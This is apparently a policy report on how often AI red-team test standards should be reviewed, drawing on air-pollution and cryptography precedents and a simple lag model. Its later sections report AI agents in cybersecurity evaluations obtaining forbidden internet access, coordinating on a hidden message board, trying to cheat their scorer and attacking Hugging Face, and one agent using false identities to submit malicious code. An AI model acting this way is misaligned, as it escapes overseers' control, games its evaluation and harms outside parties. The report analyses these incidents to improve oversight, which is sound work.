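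Qualified testers are scarce too. The European rules for financial firms require a red-team manager with at least five years' experience. A similar rule for attacks on chatbots would have disqualified nearly everyone in 2026, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Financial firms may hire less qualified testers in exceptional circumstances if they record how they reduce the risk, and a rule for AI would need a similar exception for some years.

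A smart card's chip stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so its certificate stays fairly accurate for several years. Anthropic's point release made Fable 5 easier to break, and a five-year certificate for the earlier version would have been little evidence of the later one's security. The PCI rule that a significant change requires a new test fits AI better, as long as the company doesn't decide alone what is significant.

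Developers can repair a model on their own servers in days, whereas card issuers may have to replace cards to fix a flaw in a chip. Developers lose this advantage if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall the copies. Attackers then have their own copy, as they do with a smart card, so a laboratory could score the model in the same way, by the time, skill and equipment needed to defeat its safeguards. The scores would often be low, since an attacker can remove the restrictions by training the model a little further.

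## Do scheduled reviews take place, and do they change the rules?

Scheduled reviews usually take place late, and some that agencies have promised may never have taken place. The best-documented case is the American limits on outdoor air pollution, which the government has had to review every five years since 1980. It has missed most of those deadlines, but the reviews have changed both the limits and what is measured. For most other review clauses, researchers know much more about what the law requires than about what happened afterward.

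### The five-year review of air pollution limits

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for six common pollutants. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that Congress added a review clause in 1977, as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill. The clause, quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, requires the head of EPA to "complete a thorough review" of the limits and the science behind them every five years, and to make any appropriate revisions. EPA may also revise a limit sooner. It can leave a limit unchanged, but it has to decide, and a court can examine its reasons.

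In a review, EPA's research staff first summarise what scientists know about how a pollutant affects health. A committee of outside specialists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks the summary. Policy staff then recommend whether to change the limit, and the head of the agency decides. The law does not allow EPA to consider cost when it sets a limit to protect health, but officials can consider it later when they work out how to meet the limit.

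GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA had finished only one of the six reviews by the first deadline, at the end of 1980. EPA finished two more reviews four years late and expected to finish the other three in 1989. The auditors blamed the time that internal and external checks took, turnover among EPA's leaders, and managers who waited for new studies. Waiting for new studies would be a particular danger for a review of AI tests, because hundreds of papers on new attacks appear every month and a reviewer who waited for the next one would never finish.

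EPA's punctuality has not improved much since. When EPA (2020) announced the result of an ozone review, it said this was only the second review it had ever completed within five years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* checked more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines of all kinds and found that EPA had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against regulation, and most of those deadlines did not concern reviews of limits, but its finding is consistent with the agency's own account. Some legislators would rather change the deadline, and a House bill, the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, would have extended the interval between reviews to ten years.

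Because the clause sets a date, people outside the government can ask a court to enforce it, and campaign groups often have. McCray and colleagues report that EPA began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Esworthy (2015) notes in *Air Quality* that EPA revised its limits on particles in 2013 partly in response to a court order and a consent agreement, a settlement that the court can enforce.

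The reviews that took place helped change the rules. Early rules on particles covered all visible smoke and dust. When studies showed that small particles did most of the damage, EPA switched to measuring those less than 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without the compulsory reviews, though this can't be tested. A review that considered only whether the old limit was still right would have missed the need to measure smaller particles. A review of AI tests that only adjusted the pass mark could likewise miss the need to change what the tests measure.

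The table shows the status of each limit that protects health. It relies mainly on *NAAQS* (2026), an April survey by the law firm Jenner & Block.

| Pollutant | Current limit dates from | Latest scheduled review | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024, outside the schedule | 2020, no change | In force, with appeals to the Supreme Court |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020, no change | Review overdue since 2025; no plan for it by April |
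| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018, no change | Overdue; now expected in 2029 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019, no change | Overdue |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016, no change | Overdue |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011, no change | Overdue by about ten years |

The latest scheduled review for each pollutant ended with no change. Some of those decisions may well have been right, since the evidence on an old pollutant such as carbon monoxide does not necessarily change much in five years. But an agency that wants to keep a limit unchanged can do so and still comply with the clause, as long as its reasons hold up in court.

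### When nobody wants to sue

Several reviews were overdue in April 2026, yet Jenner & Block found that environmental groups had stopped suing to force them. The groups expected the Trump administration to reach conclusions they would dislike, so they preferred no review.

The groups had sued EPA for missing its deadline on nitrogen oxides, and in 2024 the Biden administration agreed to a timetable ending in 2028. Guillén (2026) reports in *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump’s successor* that the groups and EPA agreed in July 2026 to postpone the decision until 2029, after President Trump leaves office. A lawyer for one of the groups said they were hoping for a more favourable administration.

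A court can order an agency to finish a review by a certain date, but it can't make the agency do the work in good faith. Lawsuits therefore enforce review deadlines only when someone who can afford lawyers expects to like the result. If the same system applied to AI tests, safety campaigners might go years without suing to force a review of an outdated list of attacks because they feared that a hostile agency would shorten it.

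Meeting the deadline has drawbacks too. In 2018 EPA announced measures to speed up its reviews and at the same time disbanded a panel of specialists on a particular pollutant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). EPA completed its reviews of ozone and particles in December 2020 and changed neither limit. Nobody can tell whether the panel would have changed the result, but the decision on particles did not last long.

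### How the limit on fine particles changed in 2024

In December 2020 EPA kept the limit on fine particles at an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air. President Biden took office the following month, and EPA soon identified newer studies that supported a stricter limit. It also replaced the members of the advisory committee. In 2022 it published a supplement to its scientific assessment, covering studies published since. All members of the new committee thought 12 was too high. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. In February 2024 EPA lowered the limit to 9.

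A review that ends in "no change" can still make the next revision quicker. EPA's scheduled review left the limit unchanged, but it produced the scientific assessment that the agency used four years later. EPA had to write only a supplement to it, so it could change the limit in about three years.

Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit. In November 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as a way to avoid the public procedure required to repeal the rule. EPA argued that the law required a "thorough review" before any change, and that a supplement did not qualify.

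On 26 June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously rejected these arguments (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). It held that only the compulsory five-year review had to be thorough. If EPA had to review everything before revising one limit, it could not respond promptly to new science. EPA still had to give good reasons for the change, and the court found that it had.

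The dispute shows that the word "thorough" can cause trouble in a review clause. A company could use the same argument against an agency that added one new attack to a list without first reviewing the other forty. The clause should explicitly allow the agency to make small changes between full reviews.

Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 August, raising the argument about thoroughness (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). States also filed a petition. In mid-November, both petitions were pending and the limit remained in force (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*).

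A limit also does little until EPA decides which areas exceed it, because states do not have to plan how to clean up those areas before then. Jones (2026), in *EPA Court Deadlines For PM2.5 Designations*, explains that EPA had until 7 February 2026 to classify every area. It missed that deadline, and in July a federal judge in California gave it until 6 February 2027. Lotshaw (2026), in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, reports that EPA is appealing. In October it nevertheless told the states how it would classify their areas, but said it did not think anybody should implement the limit. Even if EPA meets the new deadline, the first step towards enforcing the rule in the most polluted places will come three years after the rule changed.

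### FIPS 140 and a review that took fourteen years

A review can also start on time and then take many years to finish. FIPS 140 is the standard that the US and Canadian governments use to test cryptographic modules, the chips and programs that encrypt data. Its second edition, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001 and was due for review every five years. NIST opened the first review early, in January 2005, and published drafts in 2007 and 2009. The US Secretary of Commerce approved the next edition, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019.

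FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019, almost fifteen years after the review that led to it began.

Phasing out the old edition then took another seven years. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, companies could submit products for testing against the new edition from September 2020, and NIST stopped accepting new products under the old one in April 2022. Certificates already issued could remain active until 21 September 2026, so a government office could buy a product that summer whose certificate rested on requirements from 2001. NIST supports using such products in existing systems even after the September deadline, partly because few products with the new certificate may be available.

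The delay probably did less harm than it seems. NIST describes few major technical changes between the two editions, so the old requirements may have remained adequate. It also kept its lists of approved encryption methods in annexes and guidance, which it could update without issuing a new edition, and the main text mostly covered things that change slowly. A standard that listed attacks in its main text would have become much more outdated over eighteen years.

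FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard published in 2012, so they were already old when it appeared. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-published that standard, has its national members vote at least once every five years on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw each of its standards. Unlike most review clauses, this rule requires a decision. But members can confirm a standard with a single ballot, while revising it can take a committee years, so a recent confirmation is weak evidence that experts examined the text closely.

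### What follows from review clauses in Europe

Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke counted 178 EU laws with review clauses, of which 150 called for a full review or evaluation rather than just monitoring or a report on implementation. Forty of those 150 called for it within two years, although the Commission recommends allowing three or four years to collect the necessary data.

These figures cover promised reviews, and the study does not examine whether the Commission carried them out. It lists the reviews due each year so that members of the European Parliament can check. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Scrutiny Toolbox* describes a companion list of evaluations that the Commission has planned or is conducting, but the latest edition dates from June 2020. Someone could calculate a compliance rate by matching up-to-date versions of both lists.

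Legislators also leave out review clauses when they are in a hurry. Of 37 emergency measures that Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke examined, mostly from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, 28 had none. Officials had often adopted such measures without first assessing their likely effects, so these laws most needed review. A law on AI testing that follows a serious accident could easily lack a review clause too.

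For *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors examined 133 reviews that four Commission departments (environment, industry, home affairs and health) were due to deliver between 2013 and 2016. Of the 85 whose timing it assessed, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and more than 16 months for full evaluations. The Commission rarely explained the delays to Parliament or the Council, though the auditors accept that some arose because member states were slow to apply the law or send in data. With an average delay, the first reports under the AI Act, due in August 2028, would appear in the autumn of 2029.

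The Commission clearly stated what it intended to do next in 79 of 88 completed reviews, but none of the four departments routinely reported whether the Commission had done what it intended. Parliament reacted within six months to only 17 of the 77 reports it received, and the Council to 27. Both may have used other reports later, so these numbers probably understate the reviews' influence.

In one example from the audit, a Commission review acknowledged in November 2013 that the laboratory test for cars might not represent real driving and that cars might exceed the legal emission limits on the road. Nobody had a duty to respond to this finding, and the assessment that the Commission published two months later to support a new law on vehicle emissions took no account of it. The Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015. The cheating had already begun by the time of the review, but an earlier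 move to road tests might have exposed it sooner.

Britain's 2015 Act sets no penalty for a late review and does not require a response to a completed one. The regulation stays in force while its review is overdue. Anyone who wanted the report would have to ask a court to order it, and few people would pay a lawyer to do that.

### Thirty-two American attempts

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often American agencies update old rules as knowledge improves. They looked for cases of what they call planned adaptation, in which an agency commits in advance to re-examining a policy and someone makes a systematic effort to collect new evidence for the review.

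President Carter told agencies in 1978 to review their existing regulations periodically, and Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued similar instructions. Only Bush's 1992 initiative left a public record of results, and an economist who had advised him on it found it hard to identify any specific changes it had caused.

The researchers started with a list that two government lawyers had compiled from the 1992 reports, then asked lawyers and officials for more examples. They ended up with 32 initiatives, 19 of them run by agencies for the environment, health or safety. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had ever operated or had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that an agency had kept any of them. (Their inquiries were informal, so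 an agency may have kept one without leaving much trace.)

Other initiatives failed in different ways. Some agencies changed or abolished rules without finding out how the rules had worked. The highway safety agency ran an active programme of studies on the effects of its past rules, but the staff whom the researchers interviewed knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

Five initiatives qualified, covering air pollution limits, aviation safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The medicines programme was a weak example at the time because it relied on doctors to report side effects. Doctors had to suspect a drug they had prescribed themselves, then find time to fill in a report. A review of AI tests that relied on companies to report their own failures would probably have the same problem.

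McCray and colleagues see real reasons for agencies' reluctance to review their rules. Inspectors find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, an agency that reverses itself looks weak, and many agencies barely have enough money to write new rules, let alone review old ones. More surprisingly, the agencies' critics did not demand reviews either. The researchers guess that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups expect to lose if they must repeatedly fight richer opponents over the same rule.

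Interest in planned adaptation has grown since. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on its 2016 conference, which applied the idea to fields including self-driving cars and synthetic biology. Bennear and Wiener have since distinguished two forms of adaptive regulation. In one, officials review the evidence and decide what to change. In the other, the rule adjusts automatically by a method its drafters set in advance.

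### Which reviews happen?

The air pollution reviews have a legal deadline, and courts have repeatedly enforced it. The six promised cycles that McCray and colleagues could not confirm came from the agencies' own policy statements. NIST also set its own schedules for FIPS 140 and its taxonomy of attacks on AI, without a binding deadline, and fell behind on both. OSHA had no deadline for reviewing its workplace exposure limits and no easy way to change them, and most have stayed the same since 1971. This pattern suggests that an enforceable deadline helps a good deal, provided someone is willing to enforce it.

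Each of the five American examples came from outside the agency it governs. Congress imposed the air pollution reviews on EPA, for instance. In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The separation is clearest in aviation. After cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics alleged that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had resisted a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which was then part of the same department. Congress made the board independent in 1975. FAA staff still help with investigations but may not take part in deciding the probable cause of an accident.

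The board can only make recommendations, but the authorities have adopted more than 80% of the over 10,000 it has made. Many of these were probably minor. Still, an independent reviewer with a strong public reputation may get results even if the regulator has no duty to revise its rules. Under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the company that designed the tests also reviews them.

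EPA's advisory committee is separate from the staff who write the rules, but the head of the agency appoints its members. The committee that considered the limit on fine particles in 2022 had different members from the one that considered it before 2020, and reached a different conclusion.

The best evidence that regular reviews depend on a secure budget comes from nutrition. A panel at the National Academies, an independent scientific body, used to revise the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided its core funding until 1995. After that, the panel had to find sponsors for each review separately, and the regular cycle ended. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed money from nine agencies, two of them Canadian. The panel and its job stayed the same, so the loss of funding is a likely cause, though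 the National Institutes of Health may have withdrawn its funding because it already cared less about regular updates.

A scheduled review can also attract money for research. Congress gave EPA considerably more money to study particles than the agency had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that if a decision looks permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for studies that might overturn it.

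The effect of a duty to decide is harder to assess. The Clean Air Act imposes one, and its latest scheduled reviews all ended in a decision to change nothing. The rules for the European car test imposed no such duty, and a correct finding went unused. Automatic adjustment removes the need for a decision, as with the American toy standard, where revisions take effect unless the regulator objects. But the European Commission moved to postpone the correction for plug-in hybrids a day before it was due, so automatic changes still depend on officials not intervening.

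These findings rest on a few cases that are not a random sample. Congress may have given the air pollution limits a deadline, an expert committee and a research budget because it already cared about them. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particle pollution accounted for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation, so the limits would have attracted scientists and lawyers under almost any review clause. EPA also had six pollutants to review, while OSHA had about 400.

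The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. A better study would follow many similar rules, some with an enforceable deadline and some without, and record when each review ended and whether the rule changed. The EU's lists of review clauses would be a good place to start. Without such a study, the evidence for any single feature is suggestive at best. It is strongest for money and for a deadline that outsiders can enforce.

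## How often should test methods be reviewed, and what should bring a review forward?

A drafter who wants a list of attacks to stay current can shorten the review interval, the revision lag or both. A model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much each change would help.

### How far the list falls behind

Suppose researchers discover new classes of attack at a steady rate of $r$ a year. A regulator starts a review every $T$ years and lists every class known on that day. The new list takes effect $L$ years later.

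A class that appears the day after a review starts has to wait almost $T$ years for the next one. A class that appears the day before hardly waits at all, so the average wait is $T/2$. Every class then waits another $L$ years while the regulator drafts, consults and publishes. If four classes appear each year and each stays off the list for two years, the list lacks eight at a typical moment. In general, the average number missing is

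$$r\left(L+\frac{T}{2}\right)$$

The number varies around that average, from a low of $rL$ on the day a new list takes effect to a high of $r(L+T)$ just before the next one does. The table uses $r = 4$.

| Case | Interval $T$ | Lag $L$ | Missing on average | Missing at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 years | 1 year | 8 | 12 |
| Review twice as often | 1 year | 1 year | 6 | 8 |
| Apply the result sooner | 2 years | 0.25 years | 5 | 9 |
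| Fast route for half the classes | 2 years | 1 year, or 0.1 by the fast route | 4.2 | 6.2 |

In the last row, two classes a year take the fast route and two wait for the ordinary review, which gives $2 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 2 = 4.2$.

Cutting a month from the lag reduces the average twice as much as cutting a month from the interval. Even a regulator that started a new review every day would be four classes behind if each review took a year to apply. The lag may also be easier to cut, because it runs from the day the reviewers stop accepting new classes of attack. If they accept new classes until the ninth month of a twelve-month review, the lag is three months and the average falls to 5, without anyone working faster. They need a firm closing date, or they will keep waiting for new attacks as the EPA managers kept waiting for new studies.

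### What the model leaves out

The model counts all attacks equally, however much harm they do. Suppose half the new classes do 90% of the harm, and reviewers send exactly those through the fast route. The number of missing classes falls by a little under half, but the harm-weighted average wait falls by about 85%, from 2 years to 0.29 years. This works only if reviewers can recognise a dangerous attack when it first appears.

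Quick additions to the list will sometimes be mistakes. A class of attack added within five weeks may turn out to work only in one laboratory's set-up, and every developer then has to test for it until someone removes it.

Reviews also cost money. Let each one cost $C$, including the work it makes for developers, and let each missing class do harm worth $h$ a year. The yearly total is smallest when

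$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{hr}}$$

With a cost of \$2 million, harm of \$500,000 and four new classes a year, the best interval is about 1.4 years. If reviews became four times cheaper, it would halve. The lag does not appear in the formula, so slow drafting is no reason to review more often. (The formula assumes that a review costs the same however much it has to cover, which is probably wrong for long intervals.)

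The lag must include any time that developers get to prepare, so a three-year grace period, like the one for some PCI DSS requirements, would raise the average from 8 to 20. $T$ is the interval that actually passes, which is often longer than the one the law sets. If a review promised after two years happens after five, the average rises to 14.

An attack class missing from the list may still be tested, because a good red team will try attacks that aren't on any list. A listed class may also be tested poorly.

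### Regular updates and rare emergencies

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice asked for reviews and updates at regular intervals, such as every two years, which is close to the model's starting point. Their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, said this would let companies know when to expect changes. They thought these reviews could be less thorough than the original nine-month drafting process, which would shorten the lag. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases", and continuing guidance from the AI Office between updates.

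The Commission has since adopted the two-year interval as policy. If an emergency update dealt with one new class of attack every four years, the average gap in the model would fall only from 8 to 7.5, so keeping up with new attacks would depend mostly on the guidance.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, supported regular and emergency updates for a different reason. It thought the draft Code mostly consolidated what companies were already doing, and hoped that repeated updates would make it stricter. Companies that welcome a predictable timetable may like it less if each review makes the requirements stricter.

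A revision of the Code binds only the companies that sign it, so an emergency update could take immediate effect only for companies that had agreed in advance to accept such updates. Few companies will want to accept unknown duties, which is a practical reason to keep emergency updates rare.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a quicker mechanism. Its definition of "state of the art" excluded any evaluation method that the AI Office had listed as insufficient. The Office could thus have disqualified an old test without writing a new one, leaving each developer to find a replacement. That is less work and less prone to error than adding an attack to a list, because showing that a test has stopped working is easier than designing a good one. Signatories to the final Code accept that it must be read in accordance with the Office's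 guidance, so a similar list in guidance might have much the same effect.

### What should count as an event?

A clause that required a review after every new attack would keep reviewers permanently busy. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least checking the work. A regulator could similarly read the whole log but start a review only when an entry exposes a fault in the test method.

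Some faults in test methods begin as decisions that were reasonable when they were made. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. If a company records that it left out a test because its models could not yet use a web browser, anyone can see when that reason no longer applies.

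An event trigger for the invented Annex A might read:

> If an AI system under test acts on an outside system without permission, the Agency must, within 60 days of learning of the action, review the methods used in that test, whoever ran it. A review under this paragraph does not postpone the next full review.

The last sentence keeps a small review from postponing the next full one. If the Agency finished a full review in January 2027 and carried out a small one after an accident in December 2028, restarting the two-year period then could leave the rest of the list unexamined until December 2030.

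### Three sets of tests that went wrong

The incidents that came to light in July 2026 are a useful test of these ideas. Agents had attacked outside targets during cybersecurity evaluations run by OpenAI, by a contractor of Anthropic, and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

There were early signs at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access and using an improvised message board. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not realize that agents were communicating with each other. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had rebuilt it and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

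A review held every two years would have had about a one in thirteen chance of starting during those eight weeks, and its results would have come much later. An event trigger could have worked because somebody had seen the event, but the news did not reach the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

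The test itself was also faulty. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, called ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an unintentionally impossible task. A routine check of unsolved tasks would probably have removed some of the pressure to cheat. A benchmark needs hard tasks to distinguish strong models, so a reviewer has to find out which unsolved tasks a skilled person could solve rather than delete them all.

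Anthropic's case shows an event trigger working, although no law required it. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped running new cybersecurity evaluations and began searching the records of its earlier ones, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor, Irregular, had left them connected. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

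By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside testing under new rules, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Before every evaluation, testers must confirm that the environment is sealed. They must also check that each task is solvable in principle, tell the AI model what is off limits, and monitor it while it works. The change therefore took at most 39 days, or about 0.11 years. That is close to the fast route in the model and suggests that 0.1 years is feasible for a company revising its own rules. A regulator that had to consult the public would need longer.

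AISI had the most warning but the least time to act on it. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

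A sunset clause would suit an agent's permission to use the internet better than it suits a safety test, because when the permission lapses, the agent goes back to having no connection. A rule could make every such permission expire whenever testers move to a more capable model. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
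|---|---|---|---|
| Full review every two years | Very unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
| Review after an incident in the tester's own work | Yes, if the signs in May had reached the right people | No, because nobody had noticed | No earlier incident known |
| Review after an incident elsewhere | No, the other two came to light later | Yes, but three months after the first incident | Possibly, with four days to act |
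| Check of isolation and tasks before each run | Partly; the agents also used unknown software flaws | Yes | Partly; some tasks had faulty instructions |
| Permissions that lapse with each new model | No, the access was forbidden | No, the access was a mistake | Yes |
| Live monitoring of the test | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The 60-day clause above would have been too slow for AISI. Testers would also need a duty to stop and check their own set-ups as soon as they hear of a serious incident elsewhere, as Anthropic did.

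All of these accidents came from how people ran the tests, not from a class of attack missing from a list, so a reviewer following a clause to examine "the list of attacks" would have missed the faults. Anthropic had spent months hardening its systems before July, but says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

Private rules for contractors may not be enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts where effort would do most for AI security. Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could profit from such specifications. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The July incidents give the proposal some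 outside support, if the specifications cover containment as well as attacks.

### Continuous testing and monitoring

Testers can also run attacks continuously instead of waiting for a release or a set date. The Code already requires companies to set and justify trigger points for lighter evaluations, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or new tools. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how data on the use of a released model can feed into the assessment of its risks.

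Continuous testing finds problems sooner, but the official method still changes only when somebody revises it. In the model, continuous testing works like a very short interval with the same lag. Only the company sees the results, so periodic review is still when an outsider can ask what the company did with them.

The strongest evidence for continuous monitoring is OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched monitoring on for those evaluations. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. Outsiders did not check the estimate. The METR and Redwood Research investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI had set for the incident. Their agreement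 excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of the planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026). A clause that orders an independent investigation should let the investigators choose the dates and the questions.

### Secret items and known scoring

The usual reason for hiding test questions is that developers tune their models to them. That reason applies much less to the criteria for judging the answers. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that safety advocates and researchers have criticised the White House for keeping its criteria for testing advanced models private.

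ExploitGym's paper and code were public, and agents that reached the internet used them to work out the expected answers without solving the tasks. This is a good reason to hide anything that gives the answers away. But the agents also believed, from the paper, that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, which OpenAI's version did not do. They mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked. If they had already known, many would probably have submitted their false answers and stopped. That would have spoiled the results, but Hugging Face might not have been attacked. Keeping the scoring method secret can therefore give a capable agent a reason to attack whoever holds the secret.

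### Running the old test beside the new one

A regulator that replaces a test can run the old and new versions on the same models for a while to learn how scores on one translate into scores on the other. AISI was doing this with seven models, comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, when its agents behaved in unintended ways.

Two of the models accounted for 78 of the 122 runs. The other five had 44 between them, or about four runs per model on each network if AISI divided them evenly. Four runs can reveal only a large difference in difficulty. A comparison meant to connect one year's results to the next needs many more runs. It roughly doubles the cost of testing while it lasts, so it makes sense only when the method changes. The trial period also lets testers look for broken tasks before the new scores count.

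### Weakening a test for good reasons

Several earlier cases involved revisions that quietly made a rule or test easier. One safeguard is to let reviewers weaken a method only if they publish their reasons. The Code partly does this by requiring a company that updates its safety framework to keep a log of how and why it changed. The AI Office has also discouraged companies from using the common excuse that they can relax safeguards because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that companies may rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

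A flat ban on weakening test methods would have obstructed the repairs after July. AISI is restricting internet access in its simulated networks, which makes them safer but somewhat less realistic. Anthropic tells testers to set explicit limits, although a real attacker would not follow any. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary set-up and instructions. Testing them that way would be safer, but it would not show what they can do with the fewest safeguards, which is what the Code asks companies to measure.

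Each of these changes makes testing safer but less realistic, and someone should record how much realism was lost and why. A reviewer in 2028 who sees lower scores on hacking tests will need that record to tell whether the models became less dangerous or the testers removed the models' internet access.
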